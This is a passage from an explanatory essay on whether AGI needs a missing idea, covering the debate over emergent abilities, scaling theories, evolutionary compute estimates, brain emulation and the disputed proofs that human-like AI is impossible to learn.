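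If AGI needs only many more improvements like better data filters, an average sixfold gain each year is a good reason to expect them. But the average is little help in predicting another idea as large as the transformer, if AGI needs one, because Gundlach's team traced most of a decade's measured gains to a single switch. Similarly, in Benson-Tilt's comparison with the horse-drawn carriage, steady gains in horse breeding wouldn't help you predict when an engine would arrive.

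OpenAI's next forecast includes one claim based on a measured trend and one that is not. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7. An unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732 in November. At the pace since February, the company would enter that range in about two and a half months and reach the bottom of it in four. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, it would take roughly one and a half to two and a half years. Both estimates extend measured trends, and anyone will be able to check them if OpenAI keeps publishing its losses. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki also thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, with AI itself contributing to the discoveries, but there is no measured trend from which to project that date.

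## Is emergence an explanation or a name for the gap?

Some optimists accept that nobody can say how AI will get its missing abilities, but reply that nobody could have said how it would get the earlier ones either. No engineer at OpenAI wrote an addition routine for GPT-3, yet the largest version could add three-digit numbers and the smaller ones mostly couldn't. If abilities appear unplanned as models grow, the missing ones may appear the same way.

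*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave such abilities their standard name. It calls an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones don't. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Wei's team gathered results from several families of language model. In a typical test, the model saw a few worked examples and then answered a new question. Small models did no better than guessing, but scores rose well above chance once models reached a certain size.

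GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit numbers at 175 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters scored no better than random guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

The optimists' best example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the design or the training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using a bigger model and about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

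Two members of Wei's team also classified all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. As models got larger, scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks and jumped on 67. On another 45, no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fit none of these patterns, and on a few of them larger models did worse.

In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei concluded that further scaling would produce more such abilities. But 51 of the 137 are separate subjects within MMLU, and scores on 44 of those jumped between the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla. Size also wasn't always the cause. Wei credits 17 of the BIG-Bench tasks to versions of PaLM trained with less compute than the largest GPT-3, which failed them. Better training data or design may explain the difference. The 2022 paper says there were "few compelling explanations" for the jumps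 and that some abilities may never emerge.

### How marking can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers a less exciting explanation. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*²⁰.

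| Chance that each token is right | Average wrong tokens out of 20 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of mistakes falls steadily, to about a quarter and then to a fifth. But a graph of fully correct answers would stay almost flat near zero and then jump. A short test exaggerates the jump. A model that gets 1% of answers right has about a one in three chance of getting none right out of 100, in which case it would seem to lack the ability completely.

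GPT-3's arithmetic shows the effect. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports its accuracy on three-digit addition as 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If every answer had three digits and mistakes in each digit were independent (neither is quite true), the accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. The jump mostly disappears in these per-digit figures, because the second rise, though larger, took a model 13 times the size, while the first took one only twice the size.

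Schaeffer and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-3 and its relative InstructGPT, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly right answers, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they set more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench came from two all-or-nothing scores, one for matching the target text exactly and one for choosing the right option. That figure is probably high partly because those two scores are widely used.

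In their neatest experiment, they deliberately produced a jump. They trained image networks that got steadily better at reconstructing small photographs. When they counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

On three tasks, Wei's team had tried scores that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. One of those scores was BLEU, which compares runs of words in the answer with runs in a reference text. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU itself changes sharply. It usually includes runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero.

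This account should encourage an optimist about long tasks. If every step has to be right, a task will look impossible until the steps become reliable and will then soon look easy, and researchers can see this coming by measuring the steps. But the account also removes some of the reason for hope. The small models could already do a little arithmetic, so the large models' success at it is weak evidence that a completely absent ability will appear.

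A smooth score can mislead too. Suppose a model always gets one of the 20 tokens wrong because that token requires an idea the model lacks. As its accuracy on the other 19 rises from 80% to 99%, the average number of mistakes falls from 4.8 to about 1.2, so the graph shows a large improvement even though the model never gets the whole answer right.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that real jumps are impossible, and later researchers found some that a change of score doesn't remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks the scores rose from the start. On the other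 four, they stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. (That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's or Anthropic's losses.)

Two of those four benchmarks were sets of exams, MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, and the team rescored both with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score, which had made some jumps disappear in Schaeffer's study, improved earlier. But it can improve without the model learning anything about the subject. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With four options, a model that knows nothing and gives 100% to a random one averages 1.5. If it still knows nothing but gives each option 25%, it scores 0.75. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, a 2025 paper, concludes from this dispute that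 researchers have to judge a score against what mastery of the task would require.

The shared threshold is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the other two benchmarks were the same mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues also don't explain why it falls at 2.2, and they say new thresholds aren't guaranteed at larger scales. Still, their result is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) adds that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together in small models. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

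A real jump in ability would matter less to forecasters if they had some warning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to get that warning through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. A model that does no better than chance when given a few examples in its prompt may beat chance after fine-tuning, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker models can do so.

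Snell's team took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from different stages of its training and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. For each amount, they estimated the loss at which scores began to rise. They extended the trend back to almost no fine-tuning data to predict the loss at which larger models would succeed from a prompt alone. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one.

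On two benchmarks, the method worked with models that had used about a quarter of the compute needed for the jump, and on the other two with about half. At the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Todd assumed, that would give six months to a year of warning. But the team tested the method on jumps that had already happened. The team also predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, which nobody could check because the largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict jumps in individual training runs before they happen, with a blind test registered beforehand, which is the right kind of test for such a method.

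Even a perfect version of Snell's method would need a test of the ability and training examples, often at least a few hundred. Researchers have plenty of school mathematics problems, but they don't have hundreds of comparable examples of someone inventing a new theory of physics, the ability Hassabis says is missing.

### What would an explanation have to do?

An ability is said to have emerged when larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Using emergence to explain the ability is like the doctor in Molière's play explaining that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A real explanation needs a mechanism we can use to predict which ability will appear, and roughly when.

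*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes how a network could learn each piece of knowledge suddenly and still follow a smooth scaling law. It supposes that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, and that the network either has a piece or lacks it. One piece might be a fact, and another might be the rule for continuing a sequence of numbers. The network learns the pieces that help it predict the most text first. If the *k*th most useful piece helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), for some positive number α, then a network that has learned the first *n* pieces has an avoidable error roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α, which is a smooth scaling law.

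The team built an artificial problem with 500 puzzles to show that this can happen. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average error fell smoothly.

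The theory does predict when an ability will appear. Suppose, for illustration, that a network needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn a piece. If the piece helps with one passage in a million, the network needs about a billion passages. If it helps with one in a hundred million, the network needs about a hundred billion. Scores will jump on a test that depends on one piece but rise gradually on a test that depends on many pieces, some useful more often than others.

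The evidence from real language models is much weaker. A few tokens became easy to predict at one model size, but most became easier at several sizes. The team also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to use the same skill in a very small model. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory predicted 1.08. That result is consistent with the theory, but also with many others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how error falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps.

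To forecast a missing ability this way, somebody would have to estimate how often it would help to predict the training text. Nobody knows how to do that for scientific judgement. If Benson-Tilt is right that people leave their false starts and hunches out of what they write, the theory implies that models trained on text will learn skills like scientific judgement very late, if at all. Developers could speed up the learning by training on tasks that require these skills more often, as they already do with reinforcement learning, but they would have to find such tasks and a way to score them.

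Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, instead explain how a model could do things that nobody showed it. They imagine a list of skills and a list of passages, with lines joining each passage to the skills needed to understand it. In one of their examples, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Grammar allows "they" to mean either group, so the reader also has to know something about demonstrations to tell which. A model without that knowledge will tend to mispredict nearby text, so lower prediction error should bring better understanding.

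Arora and Goyal assume that each passage requires a random set of skills and that error falls as the scaling laws describe. They prove that competence at combinations of skills then improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion combinations of four, but Chinchilla's training data contained only 1.4 trillion tokens. A model that can handle even a tenth of those combinations must therefore combine skills in ways that never appeared in its training data.

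This theory gives optimists more support. If inventing a scientific theory means combining familiar skills in an unfamiliar way, the theorem gives some reason to expect it from larger models. But the theorem assumes that writers choose skills at random, and real writers don't (they seldom combine cookery with contract law). It also starts from whatever skills the text already requires, and doesn't identify them or predict which will come next. If continual learning depends on something other than combining skills, such as a way to change the model's parameters safely, the theorem doesn't apply.

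*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies how skills develop during pretraining and connects the order in which they appear to the structure of the model's internal representations. If that order is reliable, researchers will be closer to predicting which skill comes next, at least for skills they already know how to test.

### Does a new ability count as emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergence" itself. In complex systems, the field they study, it means more than a surprising result. Engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows. Fluid behaviour is emergent because this shorter description works without tracking each molecule. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until somebody writes its last loop, but nobody would call the finished program emergent.

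They also distinguish systems whose complexity comes from simple parts from those that absorb it from their surroundings. A quartz crystal produces electricity when you squeeze it, though nothing trained or designed it to do so. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text written by people who can add, argue and write programs. The more of the world that text describes, the less surprising it is that the model can do these things too.

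They say that to show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to look inside it for a compact new way of representing a problem. One candidate comes from a small network that was trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to form an internal model of the board. But another study described that internal model as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb.

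Their usage is in the minority in AI. They report that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with an ability appearing suddenly. *Emergence* (2025), a review of fields from physics to sociology, says that Wei's team made the comparison with a phase transition, such as water freezing, "concrete and rigorous". That seems too generous, since the team found no theory of why the jumps happen or where they occur.

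A forecaster can ignore the argument about the word "emergence", because an AI system that did a scientist's job would matter whatever people called it. The argument for looking inside the system is harder to ignore. An ability that rests on a compact model of a problem should carry over to new situations, while one that rests on thousands of special rules may not, even though both can get the same test score. Krakauer and colleagues also say that nobody yet has a theory of which tasks language models will manage just by getting larger and which need a change in their internal structure. This claim is very close to the second premise of the missing-step objection.

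They go further and argue that real intelligence does "more with less", as when a mathematician explains many facts with a few ideas, whereas language models resemble a huge collection of calculators. The 2026 proofs make that comparison harder to defend, because the new code in the Unique Games proof looks like an idea. The enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis may look like doing more with more, but computer-checkable proofs are always long.

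### What earlier surprises predict

Wei's lists allow a rough estimate of how reliable the optimists' inference is. After GPT-3 and LaMDA, an earlier Google model, 87 of the BIG-Bench tasks that had shown no gradual progress were still at chance. The PaLM models beat chance on 42 of them, or 48%. Somebody who knew this record in 2022 could reasonably have estimated a probability of about 50% that the next big advance would raise performance on another such task above chance. That forecast is better than none, and making it doesn't require knowing the mechanism behind the improvement.

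But it wouldn't have told anyone which tasks models would become able to do. Wei and colleagues looked for a pattern and found no clear one. Analogical reasoning was among the categories where jumps were most common, while there were relatively few in arithmetic, which had supplied some of the first examples.

In 2022, Word in Context and ARC, Chollet's set of coloured-grid puzzles, were both simply tests that GPT-3 failed. A larger model was enough for Word in Context. ARC was one of the 45 tasks that every model failed that year, and scaling alone didn't solve it. Scores barely rose until OpenAI began training models to reason.

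The even chance is also a poor guide to the abilities now on the sceptics' lists. BIG-Bench tasks are mostly short and easy to score, unlike getting better at a job over several months. The 42 successes also aren't independent evidence. Some researchers, whom Krakauer and colleagues cite, attribute many of the jumps to larger models being better at following instructions and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, many of the successes reflect the same improvement.

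Past surprises are a good reason to expect larger models to do more things that nobody predicted, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular ability, such as continual learning, will be among those things. AGI requires particular abilities, so anyone who forecasts a date for it needs evidence about those abilities.

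## Must anyone understand intelligence in order to build it?

The missing-step objection assumes that someone must understand how to build something before anyone can build it. This has been true of some engineering projects but not others.

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how such engines turn heat into work. Few engineers read Carnot's 1824 book, and physicists worked out thermodynamics only around 1850. Newcomen did have some science to draw on, because his engine relied on air pressure, which experimenters had studied for decades. But later engineers improved the engine mostly by trial and error. From 1811, *Lean's Engine Reporter* published monthly figures for how much water the engines in Cornish mines lifted per bushel of coal. Engineers copied the best designs, and the average amount lifted per bushel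 more than tripled in about thirty years.

An engineer who had just doubled an engine's efficiency could use Carnot's theory, but not those figures alone, to tell whether another doubling was possible. Even a perfect engine can turn only a fraction 1 − C/H of its heat into work, where H and C are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a cold side at 20°C (293 kelvin), the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%.

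The atomic bomb needed theory from the start. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a fairly small lump of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would explode. Nobody had a lump to experiment with, and one slightly too small wouldn't have exploded at all. The American physicists trusted their calculations so much that they didn't test the design of the uranium bomb before it was dropped on Hiroshima.

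Trial and error worked for steam because a slightly better engine burned slightly less coal. AI research has mostly been similar, since a slightly better method produces a slightly lower loss or higher score. This is why Demski's "infinite retries" have some value. But if a missing ability improves no score until somebody has assembled all its parts, AI researchers are closer to Frisch and Peierls's position, and they will need a theory.

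### Search and learning

Evolution is the standard example of building intelligence without understanding it. It produced a species that does physics, so understanding isn't strictly necessary.

But we would be here to notice evolution's success however unlikely it was. If evolution produces a species like ours on only one suitable planet in a billion, every such species will still find that evolution worked on its own planet. Octopuses and crows evolved clever problem-solving separately from us, which is some evidence that this part of the path isn't a fluke. They provide no such evidence about the last part, from clever animal to scientist.

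Neural networks fall between evolution and ordinary engineering, because developers understand the training procedure far better than the networks it produces. A sceptic who asks for an explanation could therefore be asking for either a procedure that will produce AGI or an account of why the procedure works. A forecaster needs only the procedure and some evidence that it will work.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that trying to build in human understanding has usually been a mistake. He claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have been the most effective "by a large margin". His examples include chess, where many researchers had tried to program in what strong players know, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation getting cheaper.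 Researchers who treat the available computing power as fixed can improve a program mainly by building in knowledge. Within a few years far more computing power is available, and a simpler program that can use it does better.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build only methods of discovery into agents, because the world is endlessly complex. He wants agents "that can discover like we can", without our discoveries built in.

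This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AGI needs a full theory of thought. But somebody still has to find the general method, and some methods work much better than others. The network that transformed image recognition in 2012 was designed on the useful assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Transformers with much less of this assumption built in later did as well when developers trained them on enough pictures. Sutton would have expected that, but the transformer was itself a new design.

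Sutton also doesn't think the lesson favours language models, which he considers a dead end. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Patel's strongest argument for that view is that continual learning will need a new architecture, however large the models get. A forecaster can therefore use the Bitter Lesson to judge what kind of method to expect, but not whether anyone has it yet.

### What would blind search cost?

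If nobody found a better method, people could in principle copy evolution and run a blind search on computers. Ajeya Cotra estimated the cost in 2020, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the main steps of the calculation:

1. The first animals with neurons lived very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago, which is several hundred million years.
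2. Around 10²¹ tiny animals such as nematode worms are alive at any moment. If each one's nervous system does about 10,000 operations a second, together they do about 10²⁵.
3. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would do about 7 × 10²⁴. That is a similar amount, but there were no people for almost all of this time, so Cotra used the worms' figure throughout.
4. Multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ operations a second gives 10⁴¹ operations.

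Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, by Kaplan's account. Repeating evolution's search would take about 10⁴¹, a million billion times as many. If a lab rents a chip for $2 an hour and gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from it, each dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. The search would then cost about $1.4 × 10²³, which is more than a billion years of the world's economic output. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach 10⁴¹ operations in 25 years, but the money would run out long before then.

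Sempere worries that even this estimate may be too low. Cotra counted only what happened inside nervous systems, but a programmer would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in, including the weather, the predators and the laws of physics. The selection effect also makes the estimate look too low. If only one planet in a billion evolves intelligence, a search that starts from nothing should expect to simulate a billion planets, which would take 10⁵⁰ operations.

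There are also good reasons to think the estimate is too high. Evolution was not a directed search for intelligence, and most of Cotra's total comes from worms that played no part in designing the human brain. Ahuja and Schmidt re-estimated the figure in 2023 and put the upper bound at 2 × 10⁴⁰, which is a fifth of Cotra's total but still 200 trillion times 10²⁶.

Cotra meant the figure as an upper bound, and expected the true requirement to be many orders of magnitude lower. Developers already have two big advantages over evolution. The first is that they know which way to adjust a network. If they had to find the effect of each parameter by nudging it and rerunning the network, a network with a billion parameters would need a billion runs for a single adjustment. Backpropagation, the standard way of working out all the adjustments together, takes about as much computation as three runs.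 Evolution has no equivalent, because although helpful mutations spread, an animal's death doesn't reveal which gene was to blame or how to improve it.

The other advantage is human text. A language model doesn't have to evolve language, discover arithmetic or invent writing, because its training data contains the results. But if text leaves out the mental habits that produced those results, as Benson-Tilt argues, training on it saves a developer only the work of rediscovering what people wrote down.

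The gap between 10²⁶ and 10⁴¹ therefore shows that understanding and computing power can partly replace each other. It doesn't measure how far away AGI is. Building intelligence with no understanding would take as much computation as evolution did. Every useful idea reduces that amount, and nobody knows how far the existing ideas have reduced it for the abilities that are still missing.

### Yudkowsky's objection

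Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this way of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary conversation that begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who published a real forecast of this kind in 1988. Moravec estimated from the retina that the human brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would match this by 2010, and expected strong AI at about the same time. His hardware projection was very accurate, as supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. A single chip of the kind AI labs now buy in bulk does about 100 times as many operations a second as he estimated for the brain.

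Yudkowsky says the date of AGI depends on three things. The first is how much computing power people have, which they can chart. The second is how fast knowledge of cognition and algorithms improves, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI would need at any given level of knowledge, and he thinks we know almost nothing about that. Predicting the date requires knowing all three.

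He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if you knew the law was exactly true, you couldn't work out when the world would end unless you also knew the minimum IQ today.

He also doesn't accept the brain as a sensible minimum for the computation intelligence needs. Neurons usually fire no more than a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do a huge number of things in parallel, while a computer can do a billion steps one after another. He says the brain's computation uses roughly half a million times the theoretical minimum energy. He is confident that somebody who really understood intelligence could build a mind that needed fewer operations than a brain.

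Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method on more modest grounds, as a way to set an upper bound on when AI will arrive. An upper bound can be useful even if it's far too high, just as it can be useful to know that a journey takes less than a year. But Cotra's report also gave dates. It combined six comparisons with biology and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2052.

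That date now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the importance of scaling, but says a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Yudkowsky had thought Cotra's dates too late, and his criticism identifies a likely reason. For the evolution estimate, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed about every two years. The later estimate by Ho and colleagues was a reduction of about sixfold a year, or 36-fold in two years. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is large enough to move a forecast by decades.

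Yudkowsky's argument supports the missing-step objection against anyone who predicts the date of AGI from hardware alone. It doesn't support a sceptic who argues for a late date, since a single good idea could also make AGI possible with much less computing power than any of these comparisons suggest.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is a route to AGI that has a written plan and doesn't require a theory of intelligence. The idea is to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford University. They argued that a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours should be enough, even if nobody understands how the whole system thinks.

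The first step is to scan a brain. Technicians preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, in enough detail to show the synapses (the junctions between neurons). In 2024 the FlyWire project completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, covering about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, covering more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons and fills more than a million cubic millimetres. Another team's images of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain would need more than a trillion gigabytes.

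In the next step, which Sandberg and Bostrom call translation, software turns the pictures into a model. It has to follow each fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses, identify the type of every cell and estimate how strongly each cell affects the ones it connects to. AI now does most of the tracing, but people still have to correct it, which took about 33 person-years for the fly's brain. Estimating the strength of connections is harder, because a picture of a dead brain doesn't directly show how strong they were or how they changed with experience. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but by 2025 nobody had turned it into a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does.

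The last step is to run the model, with a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that this would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if fairly simple model neurons were good enough, and about 10²² if the model had to include detailed electrical behaviour. The largest supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2022. In 2024 researchers ran a simple model of the whole fly brain and correctly predicted which neurons would respond to certain tastes. In 2025 a team simulated a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons, but the model was a reconstruction from many kinds of data, not a copy of one animal's brain.

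The step that looks most like a computing problem is the furthest along, and translation is probably the biggest obstacle. Emulation requires a very good theory of neurons, though not a theory of intelligence, and researchers still don't know which details of a neuron they can leave out. The route is slow because of that gap and because scanning has to grow about a millionfold.

Brain emulation is a difficult case for anyone who thinks a missing explanation means a long wait. Researchers can explain how to get from a fly's brain to a human one far better than anyone can explain how to get from a language model to AGI, yet few people expect emulation to arrive first.

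Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that AGI could be achieved only through emulation, and that emulation is impossible. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that the brain is a complex system, meaning roughly that its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings in ways that no known mathematical model can accurately predict. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that this argument relies too heavily on the word "known". Its conclusion requires that no future kind of model could succeed, which Landgrebe and Smith don't show.

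Rapaport also questions why AGI should need a perfect copy of a brain. There is no generic brain to copy, since each brain is a particular person's, and human abilities vary a great deal. A system only has to fall within that range. It doesn't have to predict the world perfectly, since people don't either. A self-driving car, for example, needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, which is a much lower standard than proof that it will never have one.

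Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, maintain their conclusion. They also reject an optimistic argument based on the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function. They are right that the theorem isn't enough, because it guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, and somebody still has to find them.

### Is learning from people provably impossible?

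A more precise argument for impossibility concerns exactly that search. According to van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, there is a mathematical proof that nobody can build a human-like AI by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage:

- Dr Ingenia can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation and something a person might do in it, with no errors or bias.
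- She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
- A program that behaves as required exists, and it fits in her computer's memory. (This grants that human thought is a kind of computation.)
- Her program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and she only has to succeed some of the time.

"Slightly" and "some of the time" have an exact meaning. If a situation takes *n* binary digits to describe, the margin above chance must be at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. With *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 2, a margin of one in a million is enough.

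The theorem is that this task is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the situation's length. The proof relies on standard assumptions that most computer scientists believe but that it does not itself prove. If the time doubled with every extra digit, a situation of 300 digits would take about 10⁹⁰ steps. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until somebody tests it properly. They add that building one mental ability at a time won't help, because building the parts and combining them efficiently would be an efficient way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

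The proof shows that Dr Ingenia's method would also solve a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In that problem, somebody gives you strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to determine which is true. If Dr Ingenia's method worked, you could give it the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. Whenever the program beat chance, you would know the labels were predictable. Since nobody can solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, her method can't exist.

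Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that this argument changes the problem partway through. Dr Ingenia set out to learn human behaviour, but the proof gives her method labelled strings that have nothing to do with people. The labels could come from any process that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic one designed to look random. A method could learn human behaviour very well without being able to crack codes. So the theorem shows that no method can efficiently learn every process of this kind, which computer scientists already knew, and leaves open whether some method can learn human behaviour.

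He shows that the argument, if it were sound, would also rule out things computers can already do. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour, so you could replace them with labelled photographs and "prove" that no computer can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a well-known photograph collection. Computers have been doing that since 2012. You could also "prove" that no computer can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

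Computer scientists often find that the hardest cases of a problem are harder than the ones that come up in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Blum and Rivest about a tiny neural network with two hidden units and one output. Deciding whether any setting of its parameters fits a given set of examples is already NP-hard, like the colouring problem in Khot's conjecture, so probably no fast method works for every set. Developers can still train networks billions of times larger because they don't need a perfect fit to the worst possible examples. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) gives a similar example. Finding the largest group of people who all know each other is NP-hard in general, but a computer can quickly find a big enough group hidden in an otherwise random network of acquaintances.

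A defender of the theorem could answer that human behaviour includes the hard cases, since a person with pen and paper can follow any algorithm. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become much easier to learn if the training data includes the person's working. Without the working, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when somebody encrypts a message with a random key the learner never sees. He thinks a repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour exactly and allow for learning methods that happen to suit it. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

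Current AI also makes the theorem hard to apply. Almost every string of letters is gibberish, so a program that picked replies at random would almost never produce something a person might say. Any chatbot that usually gives a sensible answer therefore beats chance by an enormous margin. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even their low standard, and that tests suggesting otherwise aren't rigorous enough. A rigorous test could reveal important differences between chatbots and people, but it is hard to see how it could show that chatbots do no better than chance.

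Children are another problem for the claim, because they learn to behave like people from a few years of examples. A child's evolved brain is a huge head start, but the theorem is supposed to cover every method, including one that begins with the right head start. If human behaviour were intractable to learn in this sense, it would be intractable for children too.

The dispute hasn't moved much since. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest, presents the result as established and says the sun will die before anyone creates AGI this way. Its main text doesn't address the substitution, the point they would most need to answer.

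Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either the standard assumption about hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is less decisive than his first reply. Intractability describes how the required computation grows with problem size, and a single success at one size, after 10⁴¹ operations, is compatible with almost any rate of growth. He also mentions the selection effect as a way the unlikely event could have happened.

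Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will do it before anyone proves that such a system is possible, as happened with the steam engine.

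## Could AI systems find the missing idea themselves?

Labs already use AI models to help build better ones. Optimists can therefore also reply that current methods don't have to reach AGI directly, as long as they produce systems good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing, or to help people find it sooner. This reply doesn't require knowing what the missing idea is, but it does require evidence that AI can do the kind of research that finds such ideas.

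AI researchers write code, run experiments, choose which questions to pursue and sometimes invent new methods. By December 2026, AI systems were much better at some of these tasks than at others.

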